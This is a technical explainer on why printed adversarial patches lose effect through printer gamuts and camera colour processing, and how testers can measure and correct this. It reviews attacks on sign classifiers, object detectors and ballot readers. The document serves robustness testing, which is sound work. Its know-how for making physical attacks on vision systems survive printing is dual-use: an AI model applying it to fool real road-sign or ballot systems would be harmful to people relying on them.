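# Printable colour in physical adversarial examples: printer gamuts, non-printability penalties and printer–camera colour mapping

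## From pixel value to printed colour to camera value

An adversarial example is an input computed to make a machine-learning model err. Most published examples exist only as image files. For a physical adversarial example, someone prints the pattern and places it in a scene, and the model receives a camera's photograph of that scene. Researchers use such prints to test how robust a vision model is outside a set of prepared images. Printing and photography both change colours, and no ordinary printer can make every colour that a screen can show. If a pattern has no effect in such a test, the model may be robust, or the pattern's colours may have printed badly.

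### Adversarial patches and expectation over transformation

The most common form of physical adversarial example is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern of limited size optimised to make a vision model err when it appears in the scene. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) gave the best-known demonstration, using a sticker computed for the label "toaster". Given a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table, the image classifier VGG16 output "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 is an old model and this is one staged scene, but the method is still in use.

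The optimisation relies on the neural network being a differentiable function. For any image, one can calculate how the probability of a chosen label would change if a given pixel became slightly redder, greener or bluer. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. The optimisation pastes a starting pattern into an image, calculates the gradient with respect to the pattern's pixels, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen label, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure steers the pixels towards printable colours, so the pattern can end up with highly saturated RGB values that a printer may be unable to reproduce.

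A pattern optimised for one image and one position tends to stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to deal with this: they optimise a pattern for its average effect over many random changes of view, light and colour. Brown and colleagues' version for a patch is

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

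Here $p$ is the patch and $\hat{y}$ is the label that the tester wants the model to output. The image $x$ comes from a training set $X$, the location $l$ from a set of positions $L$, and the transformation $t$ (such as a rotation or a change of scale) from a distribution $T$. The operation $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. The average cannot be calculated exactly, so each optimisation step draws new random samples and follows the gradient computed from them. *AdvScene* (2026), which evaluates fixed patches under changing views of a reconstructed scene, still describes EOT as the common way to make patches physically robust.

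Athalye and colleagues point out that EOT gives no guarantee outside the distribution $T$. If $T$ contains rotations and scalings but not the colour changes caused by printing, the patch will tolerate rotation and scaling but may fail under those colour changes. Brown and colleagues printed their sticker on a standard colour printer without allowing for printability. On a phone app whose model they had not used in the optimisation, it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest that not allowing for printability is a possible reason. That may be right, but both the model and the medium changed in that trial, so the result cannot separate their effects.

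### The chain from file to camera

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and running the model on the capture. Colour changes during manufacturing and capture, which can seriously weaken the attack. According to *TRAP* (2026), which concerns patches against robot-control models, a patch optimised only digitally generally loses its effect when printed.

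The pixel in the file is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which together specify the requested colour. By convention the numbers follow sRGB, a standard that maps each triple to a colour on a reference display.

The printer driver uses device profiles to convert these three display numbers into amounts of ink. The International Color Consortium (ICC), an industry body, publishes the profile format, whose 2022 edition corresponds to ISO 15076-1:2025. One profile converts the RGB value into a device-independent description, the profile connection space, which is based on what a standard human observer sees under a standard light. The printer's own profile then converts that description into amounts of ink.

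Somewhere in this conversion the driver meets colours that the printer cannot make. The set of colours that a given printer, ink and material can reproduce is its gamut. Printer gamuts extend past sRGB in places, typically in the cyans, but they fall well short of it in saturated blues and greens. The rule for handling the misfits is the rendering intent, and the International Color Consortium defines four:

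- The media-relative colorimetric intent scales colours so that white in the file becomes the white of the paper, and otherwise leaves printable colours alone. For an unprintable colour the printer substitutes the nearest printable one, according to IBM's *Rendering intents*.
- The ICC-absolute colorimetric intent omits the scaling to paper white, which is useful for simulating one paper on another.
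- The perceptual intent may move every colour, printable ones included, to keep detail across the tonal range.
- The saturation intent gives up accuracy of hue for vividness, and suits charts.

The ICC lets each vendor decide exactly how the perceptual and saturation rendering intents map colours, and warns that perceptual profiles from different vendors are unlikely to give the same result. The same pattern file can therefore print in visibly different colours on two printers, or on one printer under two settings. A published test that omits the rendering intent doesn't fully describe the printed pattern it used.

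Cyan ink absorbs mainly red light, magenta ink mainly green, and yellow ink mainly blue. Most printers cannot lay down a half-strength film of ink, so they print tiny halftone dots and vary how much of the surface the dots cover. From a distance, the eye or camera averages the dots and bare paper into one colour. The dots spread as they soak in, which darkens the print unless the printer's colour profile allows for it. Blue prints especially poorly. An ordinary printer has no blue ink, so it overprints cyan with magenta. Both inks absorb some of the blue light they should reflect, which makes the printed blue darker and duller than blue on a screen.

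The material limits how bright a print can be, because no ink can make it whiter. Paper typically reflects 85% to 90% of the light that falls on it, according to the ICC. Fabric and uncoated paper usually absorb ink, which reduces contrast and colourfulness. The reproduced colour is the colour that an instrument measures on the finished print.

A print reflects light, and the spectrum it reflects is the light source's spectrum multiplied at each wavelength by the reflectance of the ink and paper. The same spot therefore has a different colour under a warm bulb than under an overcast sky, and two prints that match under the standard light can differ under an LED lamp. A glossy surface also reflects the light source directly, which washes out the colour.

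In the last step, the camera's sensor measures light through red, green and blue filters, and its sensitivities differ from those of the human eye. Exposure scales all three channels together, while white balance scales them relative to each other so that a grey object appears grey under the scene's lighting. As Afifi and Brown (2019) describe in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, the camera then applies nonlinear "photo-finishing", such as tone curves and changes of hue and saturation, and stores an sRGB image. The RGB triple in that image is the recorded colour, the only colour that reaches the model. Because the photo-finishing is nonlinear and comes after white balance, rescaling the stored channels does not properly undo a wrong white balance. Automatic white balance also estimates the lighting from the picture itself, so a large, saturated patch may well influence its own recorded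 colour.

### Measuring how far a colour has moved

The distance between RGB triples is a poor measure of how much this chain has changed a pixel. Adding 30 to the red channel of pure blue, (0, 0, 255), makes almost no visible difference, but adding it to a middle grey, (128, 128, 128), gives a pinkish grey that most people would notice. Physical coordinates for light have the same problem. CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014), an international standard since replaced by a newer edition, notes that equal distances in the XYZ space do not represent equally perceptible differences.

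CIELAB is a colour space that lies closer to perception. Its $L^*$ axis runs from black at 0 to white at 100, $a^*$ from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow, and distances in it roughly match perceived differences. Chroma is the distance from grey,

$$C^*=\sqrt{(a^*)^2+(b^*)^2},$$

or in plain words how colourful a colour is. In CIELAB the addition of 30 to the red channel comes to a distance of about 1 on the pure blue and about 13 on the grey.

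"Roughly" still hides a good deal, chiefly among saturated colours, where CIELAB distances overstate what people see. The CIEDE2000 colour difference, ΔE00, corrects for this. With its adjustable weights at 1, it reads

$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

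The numerators are differences in lightness, chroma and hue, after a small adjustment to $a^*$ that matters mostly near grey. The divisors shrink differences where human vision is less sensitive. For example, $S_C$ is 1 plus 0.045 times the mean chroma of the two colours, so a chroma difference between vivid colours counts for much less than the same difference between dull ones. The $R_T$ term corrects for blues. Test pairs in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005) show the effect. Two saturated blues 4.0 apart in CIELAB have a ΔE00 of 2.04, while two near-greys 5.0 apart have a ΔE00 of 7.18.

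Sharma and colleagues note that the ΔE00 formula applies only to small colour differences, and BSI's scope for it covers surface colours but not light sources or glossy reflections. Printing errors can easily be too large for it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 requested colours. They found a median ΔE00 of 14.4 between requested and reproduced colour, with a 95th percentile of 24.9. At that size, ΔE00 is better for ranking errors than for measuring how large they look. The loss of colourfulness is clearer, since mean chroma fell by nearly half, from 60.1 to 32.7.

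### Out-of-gamut loss, repeatable shift and random variation

A single median of this kind combines errors that need different remedies. The table follows pure blue through an ordinary ink printer and a camera. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured, although the printable blue is close to what cyan and magenta ink commonly produce.

| Stage | RGB value | Change | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
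| Requested colour | (0, 0, 255) | | |
| Nearest printable colour | (46, 49, 146) | +46, +49, −109 | Out-of-gamut loss |
| Recorded colour, average of many prints and photos | (58, 52, 128) | +12, +3, −18 | Repeatable shift |
| Recorded colour, one photo | (61, 50, 131) | +3, −2, +3 from the average | Random variation |
| Recorded colour, another photo | (54, 55, 124) | −4, +3, −4 from the average | Random variation |

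No pixel value can make a printer produce a blue outside its gamut. The printable blue is 128 units from the requested one in RGB, about 72 in CIELAB and only about 14 in ΔE00, and chroma drops from 134 to 62. Different requested colours can also print as the same colour. A neighbouring pixel at (20, 10, 240) may well come out in the same ink, in which case the print loses any contrast the optimisation had placed between the two pixels. Calibrating the camera afterwards cannot recover that contrast. The tester has to keep the optimisation away from such colours, for instance with a non-printability score, a penalty on colours far from a list of printable ones.

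Now suppose the file contains the printable blue, (46, 49, 146), from the start. Paper, lamp and camera still shift it, on average to (58, 52, 128), but the shift is repeatable as long as the set-up stays the same. A tester can therefore learn the shift by fitting a colour map to photographs of a printed chart. The map predicts the recorded colour from the requested one, and including it in the optimisation makes the gradient account for the shift. A tester can also try to cancel the shift by putting a different value in the file, but this works only if the new value is printable. For a blue on the edge of the gamut it may not be, even though the map can still predict the shift.

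The remaining variation is random and comes from drifting ink density, sensor noise, passing clouds and automatic white balance that varies between photos. A map from requested colours alone cannot predict this variation, so a tester can only estimate its spread and use EOT to optimise the pattern to withstand it. Athalye and colleagues did this for 3D-printed objects because their printer's colours varied from print to print. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, they multiplied each channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and added a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15.

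Randomness that broad will also absorb much of the repeatable shift, even without a colour map. However, Athalye and colleagues observe that a wider distribution generally requires a stronger perturbation, and they expected that a finer model that included the printer's gamut would have let them use a weaker one. Testers can also lock the camera's exposure and white balance, which turns some of the random variation into repeatable shift that a map can account for.

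### What a viewer accepts and what a model receives

Print shops check colour against human tolerance. In *Predicting Color Image Match* (2017), Chung, Fedorovskaya and colleagues asked 15 observers to compare a reference print with prints whose colours had been shifted so that the 95th percentile of ΔE00 was 2.4, 4.6 or 9.8. Whatever the picture, the prints matched well at 2.4 and failed to match at 9.8. Around 4 to 5, whether they matched depended on the picture. The American tolerance for this kind of printing is 4.5, which falls within that range.

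The colours at the two ends of the repeatable shift in the table differ by a ΔE00 of just under 4 when treated as ordinary sRGB. A print shop could deliver that blue within tolerance, and the model would still receive a pixel with 12 units more red and 18 units less blue. A person looking at the print adapts to the light and to the whitest thing in view. Human vision is also fairly insensitive to changes among saturated colours, so ΔE00 gives those changes less weight. A model works on the pixel values, with only the adaptation that its training produced.

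Small changes in those numbers can add up. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simple linear classifier in which changing each input value by 0.5 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. Every change in that example is chosen to favour the attacker, but a printer's errors are not. The example makes it plausible that an acceptable shift could alter a model's output, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

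Afifi and Brown simulated wrong white balance, a non-adversarial colour error, on the ImageNet test photographs. Six classifiers of the time, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, lost between 10 and 11 percentage points of accuracy, while two segmentation models lost only 2 to 3 points. These models are old, and the colour casts were strong enough that people tend to notice them. The experiment therefore shows that the models were sensitive to colour, but not that they were sensitive to colour changes a viewer would overlook.

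An adversarial object can also fool a classifier when its printed colours are inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues photographed a 3D-printed turtle whose colours clearly differed from the digital original's, and the classifier still labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

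## Why uncalibrated prints fail, and how to tell whether colour is the cause

Athalye and colleagues had optimised their turtle to withstand random colour changes. Patterns printed without such preparation usually lose some of their effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. The colour difference between file and print is easy to see, but printing and photographing a pattern also blurs it, changes its lighting and moves it slightly. Most published experiments combine all these changes, which makes it hard to tell how much of the loss is due to colour.

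### Small perturbations through an office printer

An early reference point is *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered whole photographs rather than adding patches, changing each colour value by at most ε on the 0–255 scale. They printed the images on a Ricoh office printer without preparing them for printing in any way, then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone under normal indoor lighting. They cropped out each picture automatically and gave it to the image classifier Inception v3.

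To measure the damage they introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a transformation:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k)\,\big(1-C(X^k_{adv})\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv})\big)}{\sum_{k} C(X^k)\,\big(1-C(X^k_{adv})\big)}$$

Here $X^k$ is an original image, $X^k_{adv}$ is its adversarial version and $T$ is the transformation, in this case printing and photographing. $C$ equals 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images for which the attack worked on the digital file, and the numerator counts those that the model classifies correctly again after printing and photographing.

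Kurakin and colleagues compared three ways of computing the perturbation. The "fast" method takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one unit each. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The team tested each method on randomly chosen images and on images whose adversarial versions fooled the model with at least 80% confidence before printing.

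| Method | ε = 16, random images | ε = 16, selected images | ε = 2, random images | ε = 2, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5% | 5.1% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

At ε = 16, the least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on digital images but the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods like this one depend on subtle adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing destroy. That would also explain why the iterative methods did worse in print when the images were limited to those that had fooled the classifier most confidently in digital form.

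The destruction rate counts an attack as having survived even if the model misclassifies the photograph for an unrelated reason. In the selected set for the fast method at ε = 16, the model misclassified 18% of the photographs of *unaltered* images, although it had classified all the files correctly. The 5.1% destruction rate therefore somewhat understates how often the attack failed.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied simple transformations on the computer, with ε = 16. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% to 90% for the iterative methods. This is evidence against colour as the cause of print failures, at least for these perturbations. However, a brightness change applies the same rule to every pixel and mostly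 preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas a printer's limited gamut can merge similar colours into one. A perturbation of 16 units also adds few colours that an ordinary photograph didn't already contain, so it requires far fewer out-of-gamut colours than a saturated patch does.

Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, ran a similar simulation with patches against a ResNet50 classifier. The unmodified patch succeeded on 89.4% of images. Success was 90.8% after adding one constant to all the patch's colour values, and 83.3% with random colour errors of up to 20%. A light blur over 3 × 3 pixels reduced it to 47.8%. Shao concludes that a patch doesn't need to keep a specific colour, but the colour changes tested were too mild to establish that for printing. The constant had to keep every value within the permitted range, so it could only be small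 in a patch that already used the whole range. A constant shift also doesn't reproduce the way printing can merge distinct colours.

### Stickers, a road sign and printed ballots

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, compared patches pasted into images with the same patches printed as stickers. They attacked two older object detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, using five objects that included a cup and a stop sign. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed sticker. Printing therefore removed about three-quarters of the effect, even though the printer was an industrial machine costing about $35,000 and the camera was only half a metre away.

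Biton and colleagues name colour reproduction and camera noise as causes of failure, and go on to optimise patches with a projector in the real scene instead. Their evidence on colour is that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and the photographed stickers. This is a poor measure of the size of the error, because it counts a pixel as different if it has changed at all. A print that was wrong by one unit everywhere would score 100%, while a far worse print, with half its pixels wrong by 100 units and the rest perfect, would score only 50%. In their own control, when they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78.26% of pixels differed from one photograph to the next.

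They also report the largest difference at any pixel, which averaged 221 units for the stickers. A single pixel on a slightly misaligned edge between black and white can produce a difference that large. A better measure of colour accuracy would be the average error for each requested colour, measured over flat areas away from edges.

In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) designed stickers to make a traffic-sign classifier label a stop sign as a different sign. Their stickers for "speed limit 30" and "pedestrians" worked in 86% to 100% of photographs from fixed positions, depending on the lighting. The sticker for "turn left ahead" worked in 80% of simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting, but in only 55.7% of indoor photographs and none of the 70 outdoor ones. In a video from an approaching car, it worked in 8 of the 42 frames analysed (19%).

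That sticker had a blue area in which many pixels were (0, 0, 255), and the blue looked very different in the photographs. Feng and colleagues found blue harder to print than other colours. They also found a gap in their lighting simulation, which used gamma correction. Gamma correction scales each channel to between 0 and 1, then raises it to a power γ. Since 0 and 1 stay the same under any power, the simulated lighting never changed pure blue during the optimisation.

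To test their explanation, they darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, and success rose from 0% to 52.9%. Raising the contrast and lowering the brightness of the video frames increased success from 19% to 47.6%. They conclude that much of the loss comes from the blue, which they attribute to both printing error and sun glare.

 

The results suggest that lighting mattered more than ink. There is no sign that the sticker changed between the indoor and outdoor photographs, so ink alone cannot explain the fall from 55.7% to 0%. Darkening a photograph can partly correct overexposure and glare, but it cannot restore contrast that the printer never put on the sticker. Ink may still account for some of the earlier drop from 80% to 55.7%.

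A printed attack can fail without any error of hue. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers, none of them used in elections, that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The perturbations were grey, and a monochrome laser printer reproduced them as patterns of black dots, which came out darker and noisier than the file. Before printing, with a maximum change of 16 units, all six classifiers misread all 500 altered blank bubbles. After printing and scanning, a simple linear classifier still misread all of them and the vision transformer CaiT misread 86%, but two convolutional networks read every bubble correctly.

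Printing also reduced one network's accuracy on unaltered bubbles from 100% to 75%. Mahmood and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a denoiser, to turn scans back into something like the original files, and this restored the accuracy to 100%. They scored the printed attacks only after the denoiser, which also blurs the image, so we cannot tell from their results how much of each perturbation the printer destroyed and how much the denoiser smoothed away.

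Two follow-up studies used the same printer and scanner models as each other. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) attacked CaiT with full access to the model. CaiT's accuracy on the altered bubbles was 50% in the file and 54% in print. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) attacked the same architecture with a random search that uses only the model's output probabilities. With the same maximum change per pixel, accuracy rose from 50% in the file to 89.6% in print. How much printing weakens an attack evidently depends on the structure of the pattern as well as on the printer.

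### Scoring four versions of one pattern

To isolate colour, a tester can compare four images that differ in known ways, giving each to the same model:

1. **Digital:** the original pattern, pasted into a photograph of the scene with the position, size and angle that the print will have.
2. **Recoloured:** the same composite, but with each requested colour replaced by the colour that the camera records for it.
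3. **Mapped back:** a photograph of the real print, with the recorded colours inside the pattern converted back to the requested ones.
4. **Raw:** the same photograph without any correction.

To get the recorded colours, the tester prints a colour chart on the same material and with the same settings as the pattern, puts it where the pattern will go, and photographs it under the same light with exposure and white balance locked. Averaging over large squares of uniform colour reduces the effect of blur and sensor noise.

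The drop from the digital image to the recoloured one measures the effect of repeatable colour error on an otherwise perfect image, and the drop from the recoloured image to the raw photograph measures the effect of everything else. The gain from the raw photograph to the mapped-back one shows how much a colour correction recovers when the other faults are present. The first drop and this gain both estimate the effect of colour, but they may differ because a pattern with weakened colours may also withstand blur less well.

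| Digital | Recoloured | Mapped back | Raw | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Any | Low | The pattern was weak before printing |
| High | Low | High | Low | A repeatable and reversible colour shift |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Merged colours, or a colour shift together with another fault |
| High | High | Low | Low | Blur, glare, misplacement or random variation |
| High | High | High | Low | Colour error and another fault, each tolerable alone |

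The third row needs one more image, because merged colours keep the mapped-back photograph weak even when colour is the only problem. The tester can make this image without another print by recolouring the digital pattern and then mapping it back. If this image has already lost the adversarial effect, the cause is the printer's gamut. If it keeps the effect but the mapped-back photograph does not, the cause is something other than repeatable colour error.

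Mapping the photograph back also amplifies sensor noise wherever the printer squeezes a wide range of colours into a narrow one, because the reverse map stretches the narrow range out again. A poor result for the mapped-back photograph is therefore weaker evidence than a good one. Feng and colleagues' darkened photographs were a crude version of this third image, and the ballot denoiser produced an elaborate one, but neither came with a recoloured digital pattern for comparison.

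Visual resemblance cannot replace these scores. *TRAP* shows that a colour map makes a synthesised scene look more like the real photograph, but not how much the colour errors had weakened the attack. Kamal and colleagues found that perturbations whose prints matched their digital originals more closely were not more successful, partly because the most faithfully printed one, which changed a single pixel, had almost no effect even in digital form.

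The comparison also requires the same pattern throughout. In Acharya and colleagues' tests, one attack became stronger in print against six of eight models, but for the printed version they had trained the attack's substitute model on printed and scanned samples. The two versions therefore differed in more than the printing.

Finally, a tester needs to establish that simulated and physical results differ before attributing the difference to colour. Shrestha and colleagues obtained a rate of 0.121 in simulation and an upper bound of 0.133 from physical trials, and concluded that their physical sample was too small to establish any difference. Even if they had found one, they could not have told whether it came from the renderer, from the printer and material, or from using a diecast model indoors instead of a vehicle outdoors. A tester also needs photographs of the scene without the pattern,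 and of a size-matched control, to identify the errors the model makes without the adversarial pattern.

### How the other faults show themselves

Blur leaves the average colour of large areas about right but softens edges and removes fine detail. To measure it, the tester can photograph a printed edge between black and white and count how many pixels the transition takes, then apply the same blur to the recoloured pattern. If the score falls to that of the raw photograph, blur explains the remaining gap. Moving the camera closer should also help, provided it stays in focus.

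Wrong exposure affects the whole photograph, including the paper's white margin and any grey card in the scene. If the chart and the pattern have the same wrong exposure, the recoloured image will include the error, which will look like a colour problem. Photographing the same print at several exposures separates the two, because the ink stays constant while the score changes. Values that have reached 255 cannot be corrected, because the camera records anything brighter as 255 too.

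Glare is local, so the same requested colour appears paler in one part of the print than in another, and the pale area moves when the camera or the lamp moves. A single colour map cannot describe this because it assigns the same output to a requested colour wherever it appears.

Misplacing a print changes neither its colour nor its sharpness. To check for misplacement, the tester can measure where the print landed and paste the digital pattern there, or shift the pattern in the file to see how much error the attack tolerates. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) tests such shifts on face recognition. A 2-pixel shift did not weaken the attack against one model and weakened it by 0.72% against another.

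A patch's visibility can matter more than small colour shifts. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used a non-printability score for all their patch layouts. They found that patches laid around a vehicle worked best in the digital test, but a patch on the roof worked best in the physical test. They attribute the reversal to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

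### A worked example

Suppose a tester has a patch meant to make a classifier mislabel a mug. The scores below are invented attack success rates, each over 200 images.

| Image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Digital | 88% |
| Digital, recoloured and mapped back (round trip) | 79% |
| Recoloured | 52% |
| Recoloured, with the measured blur | 36% |
| Photograph, mapped back | 70% |
| Photograph, raw | 31% |

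Printing lowers the score by 57 points in total. Recolouring alone lowers it from 88% to 52%, so repeatable colour error accounts for 36 points. Correcting the colours in the photograph recovers 39 points, close to that estimate. The round trip loses only 9 points, so merged colours are a minor factor and most of the colour error is a reversible shift.

Another 21 points separate the recoloured pattern from the raw photograph. Adding the measured blur accounts for 16 of them. The remaining 5-point difference is too small to interpret, because a success rate near one-third over 200 photographs has a margin of error of six or seven points.

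With the colours restored, the faults of the photograph caused a smaller drop of 9 points, from 79% in the round trip to 70% in the mapped-back photograph. Shao's simulations show a similar interaction, as blur harmed patches with a restricted brightness range more than those with the full range.

The model in a real test receives the raw photograph, so mapping back is only a diagnostic step. Here it suggests adding a colour map to the optimisation first and then making the pattern's details coarser. A printer with a larger gamut would mainly address the 9 points lost to merged colours.

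## Measuring which colours a printer can reproduce

To tell merged colours from shifted ones, a tester needs to know which colour the printer produces for each requested colour. This depends on the ink and material as well as the printer model, so the tester has to measure a printed colour chart, such as the one Shrestha and colleagues made before optimising their aerial decals.

### Choosing the requested colours

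The usual chart is a uniform grid containing every combination of equally spaced red, green and blue values. Six values per channel give 216 colours, with neighbours 51 units apart on the 0–255 scale. Eight values give 512, the number used for face stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021). *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) used a 960-cell chart printed on a shirt.

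A few hundred cells are probably enough for an ordinary inkjet printer, because the printed colour mostly changes smoothly with the requested colour. In *You don't need much patches to create a good printer profile*, a hobbyist who posts as Ink stained Fingers compared prints made with two profiles, one built from 165 colours and the other from 2,880. The average colour difference between the prints was only 1.18 over 450 test colours. The extra 2,715 cells evidently made little difference, though this is one person's test of one printer, and an average can hide a few large errors.

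Even a coarse grid puts most of its cells on the surface of the RGB cube. With six values per channel, 152 of the 216 colours have at least one channel at 0 or 255. If the driver's colour management is off, these surface colours print close to the most saturated colours the inks can make, so they trace the edge of the gamut well. If it is on, the edge lies somewhere inside the cube, and many of the surface colours print alike. A second chart is then worthwhile, with more cells in the region where neighbouring RGB values begin to look the same in print.

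ArgyllCMS, a free program for making printer profiles, can add cells along the grey axis or over the surface of the cube. Its *Source Code Documentation* describes two ways of spreading the rest. One keeps every colour that could be requested close to some cell. The other uses a rough model of the printer to put cells where they should most reduce the error of the finished profile. Cells near the surface are best for finding the gamut, but a colour map also needs plenty in the interior.

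The cells should be shuffled on the page rather than arranged by colour. In the mailing-list reply *Re: RGB Printer profiling and ColorSavvy CM2C*, Gill (2005) explains that ArgyllCMS does this partly to average out unevenness in the printer. If the cells were arranged by colour, too little ink on the left of the page could be mistaken for difficulty printing the colours placed there. Repeating a white and a grey cell in the corners and the centre also helps, since any difference between the copies must come from the printing or the lighting.

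### Printing the chart

Advice on driver settings differs because test charts serve different purposes. ChromaChecker's *How to print with Color Management turned OFF?* (2022) recommends switching colour management off when making a profile, to capture the printer's full gamut. Shrestha and colleagues include the driver's conversion in what they measure, so they do not have to assume a rendering intent. Both approaches work if the tester later prints the pattern with the same settings as the chart. With colour management on, the tester measures only the colours that the driver will reach, which may be fewer than the inks allow.

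The same applies to the material and to every later treatment. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), the pattern is printed on transfer paper, and a heat press then transfers the dye to polyester. A chart for that process has to go through the press too, because the colours on the shirt differ from those on the transfer paper.

Ink changes colour as it dries, so the chart and the pattern should dry for the same length of time, commonly at least an hour for inkjet prints. *Re: ArgyllCMS quick start* (2007), another mailing-list message, describes controlling drying time and temperature and averaging six to eight series of measurements for one printer. Most robustness tests need less than that, but printing and measuring a second copy of the chart takes little extra work and gives at least a rough idea of how repeatable the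 printer is.

### Capturing the chart

A spectrophotometer lights one cell at a time with its own lamp and measures how much of each wavelength the cell reflects. Software converts the reading to CIELAB under a standard light, so the lighting in the room doesn't matter. *Inkjet printer profiling with Argyll and Colormunki* reports that repeated readings of the same cells with a ColorMunki differed by about 0.5 ΔE00, which is negligible beside typical printing errors. The instrument is slow, and its readings don't show how a particular camera will respond.

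A flatbed scanner captures the whole sheet at once under a fixed light, and ArgyllCMS can generate templates for locating the cells in the scan. However, the scanner's RGB values must be converted to CIELAB, and any conversion error looks like a printing error. The median ΔE00 of 14.4 that Shrestha and colleagues obtained with a scanner is therefore best read as an estimate for the printer and scanner together. Scanning a reference chart with known CIELAB values would show how much of it comes from the scanner.

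The third option is to measure the printed colours with the camera that will photograph the pattern. This gives the colours as the camera records them, not as the printer reproduces them, which is useful if the tester wants to know what the model will receive. The result holds only for that camera under that light. In a dim room, the camera may store white paper as light grey, and the tester's list of "printable" colours will then contain no white even though the printer is working correctly.

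For comparing printers or publishing a gamut, I would choose the spectrophotometer; for fitting a pattern to one scene, the target camera.

 

All the cells should be in a single photograph, whatever the camera. *CroP* (2019), a generator of test images for colour-correction methods, uses photographs of one large printed sheet under 707 projector lights. The sheet contains every colour because the projector's lamp changes colour slightly as it heats up, so cells photographed at different times would have been lit differently.

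### Straightening the image and averaging each cell

A photograph of a flat sheet usually shows it as an irregular quadrilateral. Shrestha and colleagues printed an ArUco marker, a square black-and-white code that software can locate, at each corner of their chart. They then straightened the scan with a homography, which moves each point $(x,y)$ to

$$x'=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

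A homography has eight unknowns, and each known point supplies two equations, so four points are enough. However, four points will fit perfectly even if one is in the wrong place. Shrestha and colleagues had a related problem in their physical trials, where they assembled a separate frame of markers incorrectly. Its width-to-height ratio came out at 0.55 instead of 1.00, and they had to work out the camera's distance another way. Drawing the expected grid over the straightened chart takes a minute and exposes most such mistakes. A homography also assumes a flat surface, so a chart on fabric needs to be stretched over a board.

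The tester then averages the pixels in each cell. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* describes averaging over the whole cell, but using only the middle is safer because blur mixes neighbouring colours into the edges. If blur reaches two pixels into a square cell 40 pixels wide, it affects 19% of the cell's pixels.

If a scanner is sharp enough to resolve separate halftone dots, averaging its stored pixel values gives a colour that is too dark. Suppose black dots cover half of a white cell. The average of the stored values, 0 and 255, is about 128. A camera too far away to see the dots averages the light instead and records about 188, because sRGB values are not proportional to light. The tester should therefore convert the scan to linear light before averaging, and convert the result back afterwards.

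### From measurements to a palette

A uniform RGB grid, like the chart of Shrestha and colleagues, is designed to include colours that no ordinary printer can make, so its large errors don't mean that their printer was faulty. The much stricter American tolerance, which Chung and colleagues discuss, applies to a 1,617-cell chart whose target colours come from a reference printing condition.

The median of 14.4 compares requested colours with printed ones, so it includes both the gamut's limits and shifts that a different request could have corrected. For a decal optimised on the uniform grid, Shrestha and colleagues also calculated the distance from each colour to the nearest reproducible one, and found a median of 8.0. This is the better measure of what the printer cannot reproduce, although the two medians cover different sets of colours, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong.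 For the decal restricted to measured colours, the median distance to the nearest reproducible colour was necessarily 0.0.

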